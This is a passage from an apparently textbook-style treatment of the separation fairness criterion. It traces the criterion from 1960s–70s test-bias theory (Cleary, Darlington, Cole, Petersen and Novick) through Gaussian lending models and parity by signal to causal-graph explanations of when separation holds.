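Separation makes the second factor, the mean squared error at each outcome, the same in every group, but it doesn't constrain the first, the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the bank's forecasts are centred on the true repayment, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars for borrowers who repay 2,000 and 2,000 dollars for those who repay 8,000. Suppose also that separation holds, so the forecasts have the same distribution in both groups at each sum. If 80 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2 repay the larger sum, the mean squared error, in millions of squared dollars, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 3.25 in group 1 and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 in group 2. Group 1 has the larger error because more of its borrowers repay the sum that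 is harder to forecast. The difference would disappear if the groups had the same distribution of outcomes, or if the mean squared error were the same at every outcome.

Equal mean squared error does not imply separation either, because squaring removes the sign of each error. Suppose the bank overestimates every repayment in group 1 by 1,000 dollars and underestimates every repayment in group 2 by the same amount. The mean squared errors are identical, but the average forecasts differ between the groups by 2,000 dollars at every outcome, so even conditional-mean separation fails. Among borrowers who repay 7,000 dollars, a cut-off of 7,000 dollars would approve everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2.

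## Did test theory use the same criterion earlier?

By 1976 test theorists had written down both equalized odds and equalized correlations, about four decades before computer scientists gave them those names. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had barred discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, which raised the question of whether hiring and admission tests were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the debate that followed. In this literature R is a test score, A is usually race, and Y, which test theorists call "the criterion", is later performance, such as college grades or success in a job. Y was usually continuous, so they worked mainly with regression lines and correlations.

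### Cleary's rule

Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. According to Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a test is biased for a group if predictions of Y from its scores are consistently too high or too low for members of that group. If one prediction equation serves everyone, a test without bias satisfies

E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r) for every a and r.

This rule conditions on the test score, so it is sufficiency limited to means. Exchanging R and Y turns it into conditional-mean separation.

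Cleary compared scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, with the grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two of them, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third they did, and the scores predicted higher grades for Black students than those students earned, so Cleary called the test slightly biased in their favour. Later research found the same tendency. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, cites a review of 49 studies in which admission tests overpredicted the first-year grades of most African American and Hispanic students by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The tests underpredicted women's grades by about half as much.

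The same data can satisfy Cleary's rule and violate conditional-mean separation. In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole works through a hypothetical case in which scores R and grades Y both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The minority's average is 1 point lower on the test and 0.5 points lower in grades. If we set the majority's averages to zero, the line Y = 0.5 · R predicts grades correctly on average in both groups, so Cleary's rule holds. But the line that predicts scores from grades is 0.5 · Y for the majority and 0.5 · Y − 0.75 for the minority. Minority students therefore scored, on average, 0.75 standard deviations lower on the test than majority students who earned the same grades, which violates conditional-mean separation.

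### Darlington's four correlations

In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed the competing definitions as conditions on ρ(R, A), the correlation between score and group. The last column below gives the value of ρ(R, A) that each definition allows when ρ(Y, A) is 0.2 and ρ(R, Y) is 0.5.

| Required value of ρ(R, A) | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(Y, A) / ρ(R, Y) | Cleary's rule: zero partial correlation of Y and A given R | 0.4 |
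| ρ(Y, A) | A rule proposed by Robert Thorndike | 0.2 |
| ρ(Y, A) · ρ(R, Y) | Zero partial correlation of R and A given Y | 0.1 |
| 0 | Score and group uncorrelated | 0 |

The product in the third row is exactly the condition for equalized correlations, cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A). Dividing both sides by var(Y) and by the standard deviations of R and A gives

ρ(R, A) = ρ(R, Y) · ρ(Y, A).

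The division can be reversed whenever all three variables vary, so the two conditions are equivalent. Darlington justified the product condition causally, reasoning that ability affects test performance and that group membership should have no further effect on the score after accounting for ability.

As a test becomes less predictive, Cleary's rule requires a higher correlation between score and group, while the product condition requires a lower one. If ρ(Y, A) is 0.2 and ρ(R, Y) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the correlation required by Cleary's rule rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the one required by the product condition falls from 0.1 to 0.05. When ρ(R, Y) is below 0.2, no test can satisfy Cleary's rule, because ρ(R, A) would have to exceed 1. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the other two. Darlington called it a compromise and warned that it might satisfy nobody. The three conditions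 agree only if the test predicts Y perfectly or if Y and A are uncorrelated.

The product condition makes the errors in estimating R from Y uncorrelated with group. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that only this condition makes the errors in estimating Y from R uncorrelated with group, but that property belongs to Cleary's rule.

### Cole, and Petersen and Novick

Colleges and employers have to turn scores into decisions, and several theorists therefore judged the use of a test instead of the test itself. Thorndike wanted each group's share of selected applicants to be proportional to its share of applicants who would succeed. Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group:

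P(R > r_a | Y > y*, A = a) is the same for every a.

Here y* is the level of performance that counts as success, and the cut-off r_a may differ between groups. The condition equalizes true positive rates, which is one of the two requirements of equalized odds.

Cole applied the rules to the hypothetical case above, with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. An applicant succeeds by earning grades above the majority's average.

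| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Under Cleary's rule, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a one in ten chance of selection, while a majority applicant who would succeed has a better than one in three chance. Cole's rule gives both a 32 per cent chance.

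The rules differ most when the test predicts poorly for the minority. Predicted grades then cluster around the minority's average, so few of its members reach a high cut-off under Cleary's rule. Cole's rule requires the college to admit more of them, because a poor test identifies fewer of those who would succeed. Cole argued that the institution should bear the consequences of its poor test. Compared with selecting the applicants most likely to succeed, Cole's rule lowered the success rate among those selected from 88 to 81 per cent and from 81 to 75 per cent in the two hypothetical cases where it fell most.

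Cole also remarked that this rule satisfies Darlington's product condition, but that isn't true in general, because the rule doesn't constrain decisions about applicants who would fail. If a college accepts those applicants at different rates in the two groups, the decision and the group still have a partial correlation given success.

In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added the missing half, equal rejection rates among applicants who would fail. They considered the resulting rule, equalized odds, but did not recommend it, partly because they thought it requires equal success rates in the groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not, and the loan table at the start is a counterexample. However, cut-offs alone rarely achieve equalized odds, because a college with two groups has only two cut-offs to choose but must equalize two rates and also fill a fixed number of places.

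Petersen and Novick's better objection to using Cole's rule alone was that the same reasoning also requires equal chances of rejection for applicants who would fail. This second requirement generally leads to different cut-offs from Cole's. They proposed that institutions instead assign a value to each of the four outcomes (correct and mistaken acceptances and rejections) and choose the cut-offs that maximize the expected total. An institution could give extra weight to outcomes that reduce disadvantage. Camilli considers this approach desirable but hard to carry out, because people may not agree on the values.

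### Measurement invariance

Grades and job ratings depend on much besides the ability that a test is meant to measure. Another line of work therefore replaced Y with the ability itself, an unobserved trait usually written θ. A test has *measurement invariance* if the distribution of its score at each level of the trait is the same in every group:

p(r | θ, a) = p(r | θ).

This is R ⊥ A | θ, which is separation with the trait in place of the response. An analyst cannot observe θ, so they have to infer it from people's answers with a statistical model instead of sorting people by it and comparing groups directly.

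Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, use the model

R = ν_a + λ_a · θ + ε_a,

where the error ε_a is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance at every θ. Measurement invariance then means that the intercept ν, the slope λ and the error variance are the same in every group. The intercept and slope determine the average score at each θ, and the error variance determines the spread. Without the Gaussian assumption, the three equalities guarantee only a weaker form of invariance, in which groups share the same mean and variance at each level of the trait. This is mean-and-variance separation with θ in place of Y.

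Measurement invariance generally conflicts with Cleary's rule. Borsboom and colleagues report that Roger Millsap showed this in 1997 for the common factor model, in which a single trait underlies the scores. If groups differ in the trait, a test can satisfy both conditions only in some "esoteric situations".

For example, suppose θ has a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, with an average of 1 in the higher group and 0 in the lower. The score is θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the test measures both groups in the same way. Half the variance in scores within each group is noise, so the best estimate of a person's θ is halfway between their score and their group's average. For someone who scores 1, the estimate is 1 in the higher group and 0.5 in the lower. If grades depend on θ in the same way in both groups, students in the lower group will on average earn worse grades than students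 in the higher group with the same score. An equation that predicts grades from scores and is fitted to the higher group will therefore overpredict the lower group's grades.

Borsboom and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain part of the overprediction found in practice. If so, overprediction is weak evidence for Cleary's interpretation, that the test favours the minority. They also note that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group can make a test satisfy Cleary's rule when the groups differ in average ability. This is one reason they prefer to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance.

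Their own theorem is about selection. Suppose everyone with θ above 0 is suitable, and everyone with a score above 0 passes. With the same noise as before, a person with θ = 1 fails 16 per cent of the time and a person with θ = 2 fails 2 per cent of the time, whatever their group. In the lower group, 80 per cent have θ = 1 and the rest have θ = 2, and in the higher group the proportions are reversed. All of them are suitable, but 13 per cent of the lower group fail and only 5 per cent of the higher group. The rates differ because "suitable" includes people with different abilities, just as the 1,000-dollar bands included borrowers with different repayments.

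For Gaussian traits with equal variances, Borsboom and colleagues prove that an invariant test with a common cut-off always has a higher true positive rate in the group with the higher average. Its false positive rate is also higher there. The same problem arises when Y is observed, since a test can satisfy separation given exact grades and still violate Cole's rule once the college divides grades into success and failure.

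To equalize the error rates, an institution would need different cut-offs for different groups. Borsboom and colleagues say such cut-offs are widely considered unfair, if not illegal. From 1981, the US employment service experimented with a related practice, in which it scored job applicants separately within racial and ethnic groups and referred the highest scorers in each. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993), Congress outlawed race-based score adjustments in 1991.

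### Biased questions and biased outcomes

Test developers also applied the idea to individual questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Since an answer is either right or wrong, equal chances at each ability level mean that the answer is independent of group given ability, which is separation. In practice, developers usually measure ability by the total test score.

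Stricker (1982), in *Identifying test items that perform differentially in population subgroups*, measured how differently a question works across groups by the partial correlation between the question and race or sex, given the total score. Setting this correlation to zero gives Darlington's product condition, with the question as R and the total score as Y. Stricker tried the measure on verbal questions from the GRE, an American test for graduate admission, and compared it with a method that fits a curve for the chance of a correct answer at each ability level. The two methods flagged similar proportions of questions. They agreed on which questions worked differently for men and women, but not for Black and white examinees. The flagged questions were mostly ordinary in type and content, except that those with female content tended to work differently for men and women.

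A flagged question is not necessarily unfair. Camilli describes a study in which mathematics word problems, relative to computation problems, were harder for African American examinees than for other examinees. Whether to remove such problems depends on whether the test is supposed to measure reading as well as mathematics.

Conditioning on the total score also fails to detect bias when every question disadvantages a group to the same degree, because the total score then has the same bias and no single question stands out. The Commission therefore accepted question-level checks only for tests that had already passed a check like Cleary's. But by Millsap's result, a test that passes Cleary's check will generally lack measurement invariance if the groups differ in ability.

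Cleary's check also relies on Y. Thorndike observed in 1971 that the debate had assumed a measure of success that was "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". If supervisors underrate one group, a test that exactly reproduces their ratings satisfies both Cleary's rule and separation. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Camilli cites a 2002 study of employment tests in which white and African American workers differed by one standard deviation on cognitive tests and by a third of a standard deviation on measures of job performance. The difference in performance was only a tenth of a standard deviation when the measures were objective tests instead of subjective ratings.

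### Why the debate subsided

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection, with Petersen and Novick's paper as the lead article. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that research on quantitative definitions of fairness almost stopped immediately afterwards. The definitions conflicted, and statistics could not determine which one to adopt. Several participants concluded that the disagreement was about values. Darlington had already proposed that institutions state openly how much lower a minority applicant's expected performance could be than a majority applicant's for the two to be equally desirable. Novick and Petersen thought the formulas obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. Congress and the courts gave no clear answer either.

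Question-level checks were more manageable for test producers, because they could compare each question with a total score that they controlled. By 1993 the Commission reported that most testing experts preferred Cleary's definition, often supplemented by these checks. Cole, by then an executive at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, told the Commission that no single number could establish whether a test was fair. In 2001 Cole called the results of the research that began in the late 1960s "ultimately disappointing".

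## Why do accurate regression predictions usually violate separation?

In Cole's hypothetical case, one regression line predicted grades correctly on average in both groups, yet minority students had scored lower than majority students who earned the same grades. Accurate predictions of a quantity usually show this pattern when chance affects the outcome and the groups differ on average. Baer and colleagues explain it using a lending model with Gaussian ratings and noise, which allows exact calculations.

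### A credit rating and a noisy outcome

A bank knows each applicant's credit rating X and group A. It wants to predict Y, which we can take to be its profit on the loan in thousands of dollars, with losses as negative numbers. Ratings in group A have mean μ_A and variance σ_A². In both groups,

Y = X + ε,

where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of the rating and the group. It represents whatever affects the loan but doesn't show in the rating, such as a later illness or a windfall. Applicants with the same rating have the same expected outcome, whatever their group, so the rating itself is not biased.

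Suppose the two groups are the same size, the average rating is 0 in the lower group and 2 in the higher group, and all the variances are 1. The prediction R = X misses by ε, so its mean squared error is 1, the smallest of any function of X and A.

To check separation, we need the distribution of X given Y and A. Within each group, Y has mean μ_A and variance 2, of which the rating contributes 1 and the noise 1. The covariance of X and Y within the group is 1, so the line that predicts X from Y has slope 1/2:

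E(X | Y = y, A) = μ_A + ½(y − μ_A) = ½μ_A + ½y.

The variance of X around this line is 1 − 1²/2 = ½. For other variances, let ρ_A = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ²) be the share of the outcome's variance in group A that comes from the rating. Then, given A and Y = y, X is Gaussian with mean (1 − ρ_A)μ_A + ρ_A·y and variance ρ_A·σ².

At outcome y, the prediction R = X therefore averages y/2 in the lower group and y/2 + 1 in the higher group. These averages differ by 1 at every outcome, so even conditional-mean separation fails.

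This is regression to the mean within each group. A loan that earns exactly 2 is an unusually good result in the lower group, and for borrowers with that result the rating X averages 1 and luck ε averages 1. In the higher group 2 is an ordinary result, so X averages 2 and ε averages 0. The bank can't foresee luck, so among these borrowers it predicts less, on average, for the lower group. If it lends only on predictions above 1.5, it approves 76 per cent of the higher group's borrowers with this outcome and 24 per cent of the lower group's.

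Borsboom and colleagues' example in test theory relies on the same effect, but there the noise is in the score instead of the outcome.

If both groups have the same ρ, the difference between their average predictions at a given outcome is (1 − ρ) times the difference between their average ratings. This is zero only if the outcome contains no noise (ρ = 1) or the groups have the same average rating. Otherwise, the most accurate prediction violates separation.

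### Correcting the prediction

The formula for E(X | Y = y, A) also shows how to remove the violation. Subtracting ½μ_A from X leaves an average of ½y in both groups, and doubling the result gives an average of y. The corrected prediction is

R = 2X − μ_A.

Given Y = y, the prediction is Gaussian with mean y and variance 4 × ½ = 2 in both groups, so separation holds. It behaves like a measurement of Y with the same noise in both groups, even though the bank computes it from X and A without seeing Y.

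The corrected prediction has a mean squared error of 2, twice that of R = X. The bank would get the same error by ignoring the rating and predicting each applicant's group average. Baer and colleagues call their correction the "optimal linear prediction". Its average at each outcome equals that outcome, but at least one other linear prediction that satisfies separation has a smaller squared error.

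To find the most accurate one, consider any linear prediction k + bX + h(A), where h(A) is an adjustment for the group. At outcome y its average is k + ½by + ½bμ_A + h(A). This is the same in both groups only if h(A) = −½bμ_A, apart from a constant that k can absorb. Every linear prediction that satisfies separation is therefore a constant plus a multiple of 2X − μ_A. The best multiple follows from treating 2X − μ_A as a noisy reading of Y:

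1. Over the whole population, Y has mean 1 and variance 3: 2 within the groups and 1 between them.
2. The reading adds noise with variance 2, independent of Y. The best slope for predicting Y from it is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.
3. The reading also has mean 1, so the intercept is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
4. The prediction is 0.4 + 0.6 · (2X − μ_A) = 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A.
5. Its mean squared error is 3 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 1.2.

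Woodworth and colleagues' Theorem 5, which corrects the best linear predictor to satisfy equalized correlations, gives the same answer. With the groups coded as 0 and 1, cov(Y, A) is 0.5, var(Y) is 3, cov(X, Y) is 2 and var(A) is 0.25, so the theorem's α is 1.2. Its formula gives 0.4 + 1.2X − 1.2A, which matches because μ_A = 2A. Although A is not Gaussian here, equalized correlations still implies separation because any linear prediction has the same slope and spread in both groups.

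The table compares four predictions. The last two columns show what each one gives an applicant with X = 1.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Difference between groups at a given outcome | X = 1, lower group | X = 1, higher group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2X − μ_A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 for everyone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Separation raises squared error by 20 per cent here, much less than the paper's correction suggests. But two applicants with a rating of 1, whose loans each have an expected profit of 1, now receive predictions of 1.6 and 0.4 if they belong to different groups. Whether this is unfair is a separate question. The bank also overestimates the lower group's average outcome by 0.4 and underestimates the higher group's by the same amount.

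Nonlinear predictions don't avoid this problem. With Gaussian noise, two different functions of 2X − μ_A can't have the same distribution at every outcome. Any prediction from X and A that satisfies separation must therefore be the same function of 2X − μ_A in both groups, perhaps with added randomness. The best such function is slightly curved and lowers the error from 1.2 to about 1.199.

A bank that may not use A is worse off. In this example, the only functions of X alone that satisfy separation are those whose values repeat each time X increases by 1, such as the fractional part of X, and these are almost useless for predicting the outcome.

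### When one group's ratings vary more

So far, subtracting a multiple of the group mean has been enough. Now let the variance of X be 3 in the lower group and leave everything else unchanged. The rating then accounts for three quarters of the outcome's variance in the lower group and half in the higher group. The same correction, with each group's own ρ_A, gives:

| Group | Distribution of X at outcome y | Corrected prediction | Its mean at y | Its variance at y |
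|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | mean ¾y, variance ¾ | 4X/3 | y | 4/3 |
| Higher | mean 1 + ½y, variance ½ | 2X − 2 | y | 2 |

The corrected predictions satisfy conditional-mean separation without randomizing anyone's prediction. They don't satisfy separation, because the lower group's predictions lie closer to the true outcomes. Rescaling can't fix this. Multiplying a group's predictions by b multiplies their slope in y by b and their variance by b², so equalizing the variances makes the averages differ.

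Baer and colleagues therefore add random noise to the predictions for the group with less spread. In general the noise has variance (c − 1/ρ_A)σ², where c is the largest value of 1/ρ_A in any group. Here c is 2, so the bank adds noise with variance 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 to the lower group's predictions and none to the higher group's. This makes predictions for the lower group, which the bank can predict better, as imprecise as those for the higher group. Baer and colleagues call the noise "Harrison Bergeron-esque", after the Kurt Vonnegut story in which the state handicaps able people to make everyone equal.

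Woodworth and colleagues observed that for many distributions, the only deterministic predictors that satisfy separation are constant. This example has such a distribution, so any useful prediction that satisfies separation has to randomize in the lower group.

Requiring full separation rather than only conditional-mean separation increases the error further here. Without any fairness condition, the smallest mean squared error is still 1. The best linear prediction under conditional-mean separation has an error of 20/17, or about 1.18. Among linear predictions with added noise, the best one that satisfies full separation has an error of 4/3, or about 1.33.

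Mean-and-variance separation requires equal variances, so it also requires the noise. For linear predictions with Gaussian noise, it is equivalent to full separation, because X, and therefore any such prediction, is Gaussian at each outcome in each group. The two conditions can differ when the noise is not Gaussian. If the bank instead tossed a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.82, the variances would match but the distributions would not.

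*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes in which unequal noise has a worse effect. A decision maker sees a reading of each person's true outcome, and the reading is sometimes wrong. If errors are equally common in both groups, following the reading satisfies equalized odds. If the same total number of errors all fall in one group instead, following the reading is just as accurate overall, but the only rules that satisfy equalized odds ignore the reading and have an error rate of one half.

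This happens when the decision depends on the reading alone. Let p₁ be the chance of approval after a positive reading and p₀ the chance after a negative one. In the group without errors, people with a positive outcome are approved with probability p₁. In the other group, some people with a positive outcome have negative readings, so the approval rate among people with a positive outcome is a weighted average of p₁ and p₀. The two groups' rates are equal only if p₁ = p₀. A decision maker who also knew the group could add errors to the accurate group's readings, as the bank adds noise, and still keep some of the information.

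Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, warn that randomness is troubling in high-stakes decisions and that people may misuse random predictions in ways that end up making them deterministic. For example, if a bank ran the lower group's predictions many times and averaged the results, it would remove the noise, and separation would fail again.

### Beyond Gaussian data

Separation is unusually easy to achieve in a Gaussian model with equal variances, because learning a person's group shifts the distribution of X at a given outcome without changing its shape, so one subtraction cancels the effect. Tang and Zhang study a model in which the feature is a multiple of A plus its own random variation, and the response Y is a weighted sum of the feature, an unmeasured variable that also depends on A, and noise. They prove that if the random variation in the feature and the total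 noise in the response are not both Gaussian, no linear prediction that uses the feature satisfies separation. The proof assumes that the feature affects Y, that Y depends on A, and that the densities are smooth and positive everywhere.

Their proof uses the logarithm of the joint density of A, R and Y. Under separation, it is the sum of a term in a and y and a term in r and y, so its mixed derivative with respect to a and r is zero. In the linear model, that derivative combines the second derivatives of two log densities, one for the feature's variation and one for the noise. These second derivatives can cancel everywhere only if both are constant, and only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative. Because the proof differentiates with respect to a, it applies most directly to continuous attributes such as age.

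When both are Gaussian, even if A is not, Tang and Zhang derive the only ratio of weights on A and X that satisfies separation. In the loan model with equal variances, their formula again gives multiples of X − ½μ_A.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, randomized predictions can satisfy separation while still depending on the inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such predictions are accurate. In simulations with non-Gaussian data, they trained neural networks with a penalty for violating separation. A test of conditional independence rejected separation almost every time for networks with deterministic outputs. Networks that received an additional random input often passed, provided the test sample was not too large compared with the training sample of 200. The randomized networks had therefore come closer to separation but had not necessarily reached it.

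Noise that ignores the structure of the problem does not help. On data about crime in American communities, Tang and Zhang found that a linear model with a random input had no clear advantage over one without. They explain that if the deterministic part of such a model violates separation, adding independent noise will not fix the violation. In the loan example too, the bank must first correct the averages and then add a different amount of noise for each group.

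Yes-or-no outcomes also contain noise. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* shows that the best possible score, the probability that Y = 1 given X and A, has a separation gap of at least C · Q. C is the share of the variance in Y that X and A leave unexplained, and Q is the average distance between a group's rate of positive outcomes and the overall rate.

For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other repay their loans. The overall rate is 60 per cent, so Q is 0.2. If the features explain half the variance in repayment, the best score has a separation gap of at least 0.1. This bound falls by at most twice the square root of any additional mean squared error, so a score must also violate separation if its mean squared error is less than 0.0025 above that of the best score.

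More data therefore does not solve the problem. The same paper tested this on census records of about 49,000 people, training a model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. As the number of training examples grew, the model became more accurate and came closer to satisfying sufficiency, but the separation gap did not shrink.

### The appeal to the perfect prediction

These results weaken one of the original arguments for separation. Hardt and colleagues objected that independence, unlike separation, rules out the perfect prediction R = Y, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". They added that more accurate predictions make separation easier to achieve, so the goals of fairness and accuracy are aligned.

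Baer and colleagues reply that R = Y is the wrong ideal when the response contains noise. They divide the response into noise and the *signal* θ, the part that the features and group determine, which is usually the conditional mean E(Y | X, A). In the loan model the signal is X. Nobody can predict the noise, so the best attainable prediction is the signal, which violates separation. They think that accepting R = Y does little to support separation as a criterion, because R = Y is unattainable and separation rejects the best prediction that is attainable.

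In the table of four predictions, three satisfy separation, and the most accurate of these has an error of 1.2. To reduce the error to 1, the bank has to use R = X, which violates separation. With the available features fixed, greater accuracy eventually requires giving up separation.

The bound for binary outcomes suggests that the problem extends beyond regression. A bank cannot foresee exactly who will default or exactly how much each borrower will repay, and its best score violates separation in both cases. Baer and colleagues attribute the appeal of the perfect prediction to the "discrete classification setting". Classification only makes perfect prediction seem more attainable, because a yes-or-no decision can take the same values as the outcome.

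However, the division between signal and noise depends on what the bank measures. Suppose it finds a new feature V, with the same distribution in both groups, that accounts for 0.9 of the noise variance of 1. The signal is now X + V, and the best prediction's error falls from 1 to 0.1, as does the difference between the groups' average predictions at a given outcome. Hardt and colleagues' claim is correct for improvements of this kind, and it is part of their case that separation encourages institutions to collect better features. Baer and colleagues' objection is strongest when the remaining noise really is unpredictable, for example when it comes from an illness that begins after the loan.

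### Parity by signal

Baer and colleagues propose to condition on the signal instead of the response. A prediction satisfies *parity by signal* if

R ⊥ A | θ.

To define θ in general, they write the response as a function of θ and noise that is independent of the features and the group. The criterion then requires that people with the same signal θ have the same distribution of predictions in every group. They relate this to an earlier proposal by Dwork and colleagues that similar people should be treated similarly, and treat the signal as a perfect measure of similarity.

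In the loan model, R = X satisfies parity by signal, because everyone with the same signal receives the same prediction. The prediction 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A violates it, because applicants with a signal of 1 receive 1.6 or 0.4 depending on their group. With equal variances, the only predictions that satisfy both separation and parity by signal are constants and useless ones such as the fractional part of X.

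The signal itself always satisfies parity by signal, however it uses group membership. Suppose the bank collects no features and knows only each borrower's group. The best it can do is predict the group averages, which are 0 for the lower group and 2 for the higher group. Given what the bank knows, these averages are the signal, so the predictions satisfy parity by signal even though they depend only on the group. They violate separation by a wide margin, because two borrowers with the same outcome receive predictions 2 apart if they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues designed their criterion to prohibit this use of A as a proxy for Y.

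Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the signal θ is generally unknown. An auditor can estimate it, but the bank's prediction R is also an estimate of it. An auditor who used R in place of θ would be comparing R with itself, so the test would always pass.

They therefore offer a variant, *parity by S*, which requires R ⊥ A | S for another prediction S that the auditor believes is more accurate than R. Suppose the bank predicts X for everyone, but applicants in the lower group earn it 1 more than their ratings suggest, and S accounts for this difference. Among applicants with S = 2, the bank predicts 2 in the higher group and 1 in the lower group. Parity by S fails because the bank underrates applicants in the lower group.

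Baer and colleagues point to a similar comparison, a statistical test that Simoiu and colleagues developed in 2017 for police searches. It estimates the probability that a person is carrying contraband and checks whether officers search people of some races at lower values of this probability than people of other races. In our notation, R is the decision to search and S is the estimated probability. Another similar comparison is between a regression that uses the same coefficients for everyone and one that fits separate coefficients for each group. A standard likelihood ratio test can show whether the separate coefficients fit the data better.

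If S is less accurate than the auditor believes, a fair prediction may fail the audit and an unfair one may pass. If S and the audited prediction come from models fitted to the same records, bias in how those records measure the outcome can affect both, and the auditor will not detect it by comparing them.

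## Which causal structures make separation hold?

In the Gaussian loan model, separation fails for one family of distributions. Baer and colleagues also give an explanation that assumes no particular distributions and uses only a diagram of which variables influence which. The most important factor is whether the features come before or after the response. Separation usually fails when they come before it, as income comes before repayment, but can hold when they are effects of it, as symptoms are effects of a disease.

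### Reading independence from a graph

The diagrams are directed acyclic graphs. Each variable is a node, an arrow means that one variable influences another, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A path is any connected sequence of arrows, whichever way they point. Two variables can be dependent only if at least one path between them is open.

In a chain such as race → credit rating → approval, the path is open, and holding the middle variable fixed closes it. Among applicants with the same rating, race and approval are independent. A path through a common cause works the same way. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings, so the two are associated, but not among days with the same temperature.

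A common effect does the opposite. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty, and the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, though, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. The path battery → failure ← tank is closed, but holding the failure fixed opens it. Holding an effect of the failure fixed, such as a call to a mechanic, also opens it.

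Separation requires R and A to be independent once Y is fixed. A graph guarantees this if fixing Y leaves every path between R and A closed. In the simplest such graph, which *Classification* uses to illustrate the criterion, the only path between A and R runs through Y.

### The loan graph

Baer and colleagues' first graph concerns a lender that wants to predict repayment. Race affects hair colour and credit rating, the rating affects repayment, and so does the interest rate on the loan:

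race → hair colour

race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

In this example, a lender predicts repayment from one feature at a time. Hair colour is associated with repayment only because race influences both, so a lender who uses it is using a noisy version of race. The path race → hair colour → R, where R is the prediction, does not pass through repayment, so conditioning on repayment does not block it and separation fails, as one would hope when a prediction relies on a proxy for race.

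A prediction from the credit rating fails separation for the same reason. The path race → credit rating → R is open, and repayment is an effect of the rating, not a step on that path. Whether someone repaid only partly reveals their rating, because chance also affects repayment. Among people with the same repayment outcome, the rating is therefore still associated with race.

In this graph, the interest rate is independent of race and credit rating, although lenders usually charge risky borrowers more. A prediction R made from the rate alone therefore satisfies independence. But repayment is a common effect of credit rating and interest rate, so conditioning on it opens the path race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate → R, and separation can fail.

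For example, suppose each group has 100 applicants, half of whom pay a high rate. Group 1 has 80 applicants with good ratings, and group 2 has 20. Applicants default only if they have both a high rate and a poor rating.

| Group | Repayers, low rate | Repayers, high rate | Defaulters, low rate | Defaulters, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If a bank predicts that everyone with a low rate will repay, it predicts repayment for 50 people in each group. Its true positive rate is 50/90 (56 per cent) in group 1 and 50/60 (83 per cent) in group 2. Anyone who repaid at a high rate must have had a good rating, and good ratings are more common in group 1. The rate is therefore associated with group among repayers, although not among applicants as a whole.

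Baer and colleagues had hoped for a criterion that allows the credit rating and forbids hair colour. In this graph, both violate separation, as does the innocuous interest rate.

### Faithfulness and cancellation

Two variables are independent if every path between them is closed, but they can also be independent when a path is open. To conclude that separation fails in the loan graph, we therefore have to assume that the distribution is *faithful* to the graph, meaning that its only independences are those the closed paths imply.

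Faithfulness can fail when two open paths cancel, as with the bank's corrected prediction 2X − μ_A in the Gaussian loan model. Race affects this prediction both through the rating X and directly, through the group average μ_A. Given the outcome, the two effects cancel exactly, so separation holds even though both paths are open.

Exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by accident. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) cites the usual justification for assuming faithfulness, a 1995 result that in discrete and Gaussian models the unfaithful cases have measure zero. This means that arrow strengths drawn at random from a continuous distribution would cancel with probability zero. But a bank that enforces separation deliberately looks for the one combination that cancels, so faithfulness is a poor assumption about any prediction designed or trained to satisfy separation.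 The graph can still show that separation won't come about by itself.

### The job advertisement graph

The second graph, which Baer and colleagues adapt from an example by Barocas and colleagues, describes an advertiser who wants to show a programming job to programmers. Gender affects whether a user is a programmer, and being a programmer affects whether the user visits stackexchange.com, a site with many questions about programming. Gender also affects whether the user visits pinterest.com, which has no other connection with the occupation:

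gender → programmer → visits stackexchange.com

gender → visits pinterest.com

In this example, the response Y is whether someone is a programmer. A prediction based on visits to Pinterest fails separation, just as hair colour did. A prediction based on visits to Stack Exchange is connected to gender only through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks the connection. Any function of those visits therefore satisfies separation, whether or not it is accurate. Here separation does distinguish a reasonable feature from a suspicious one.

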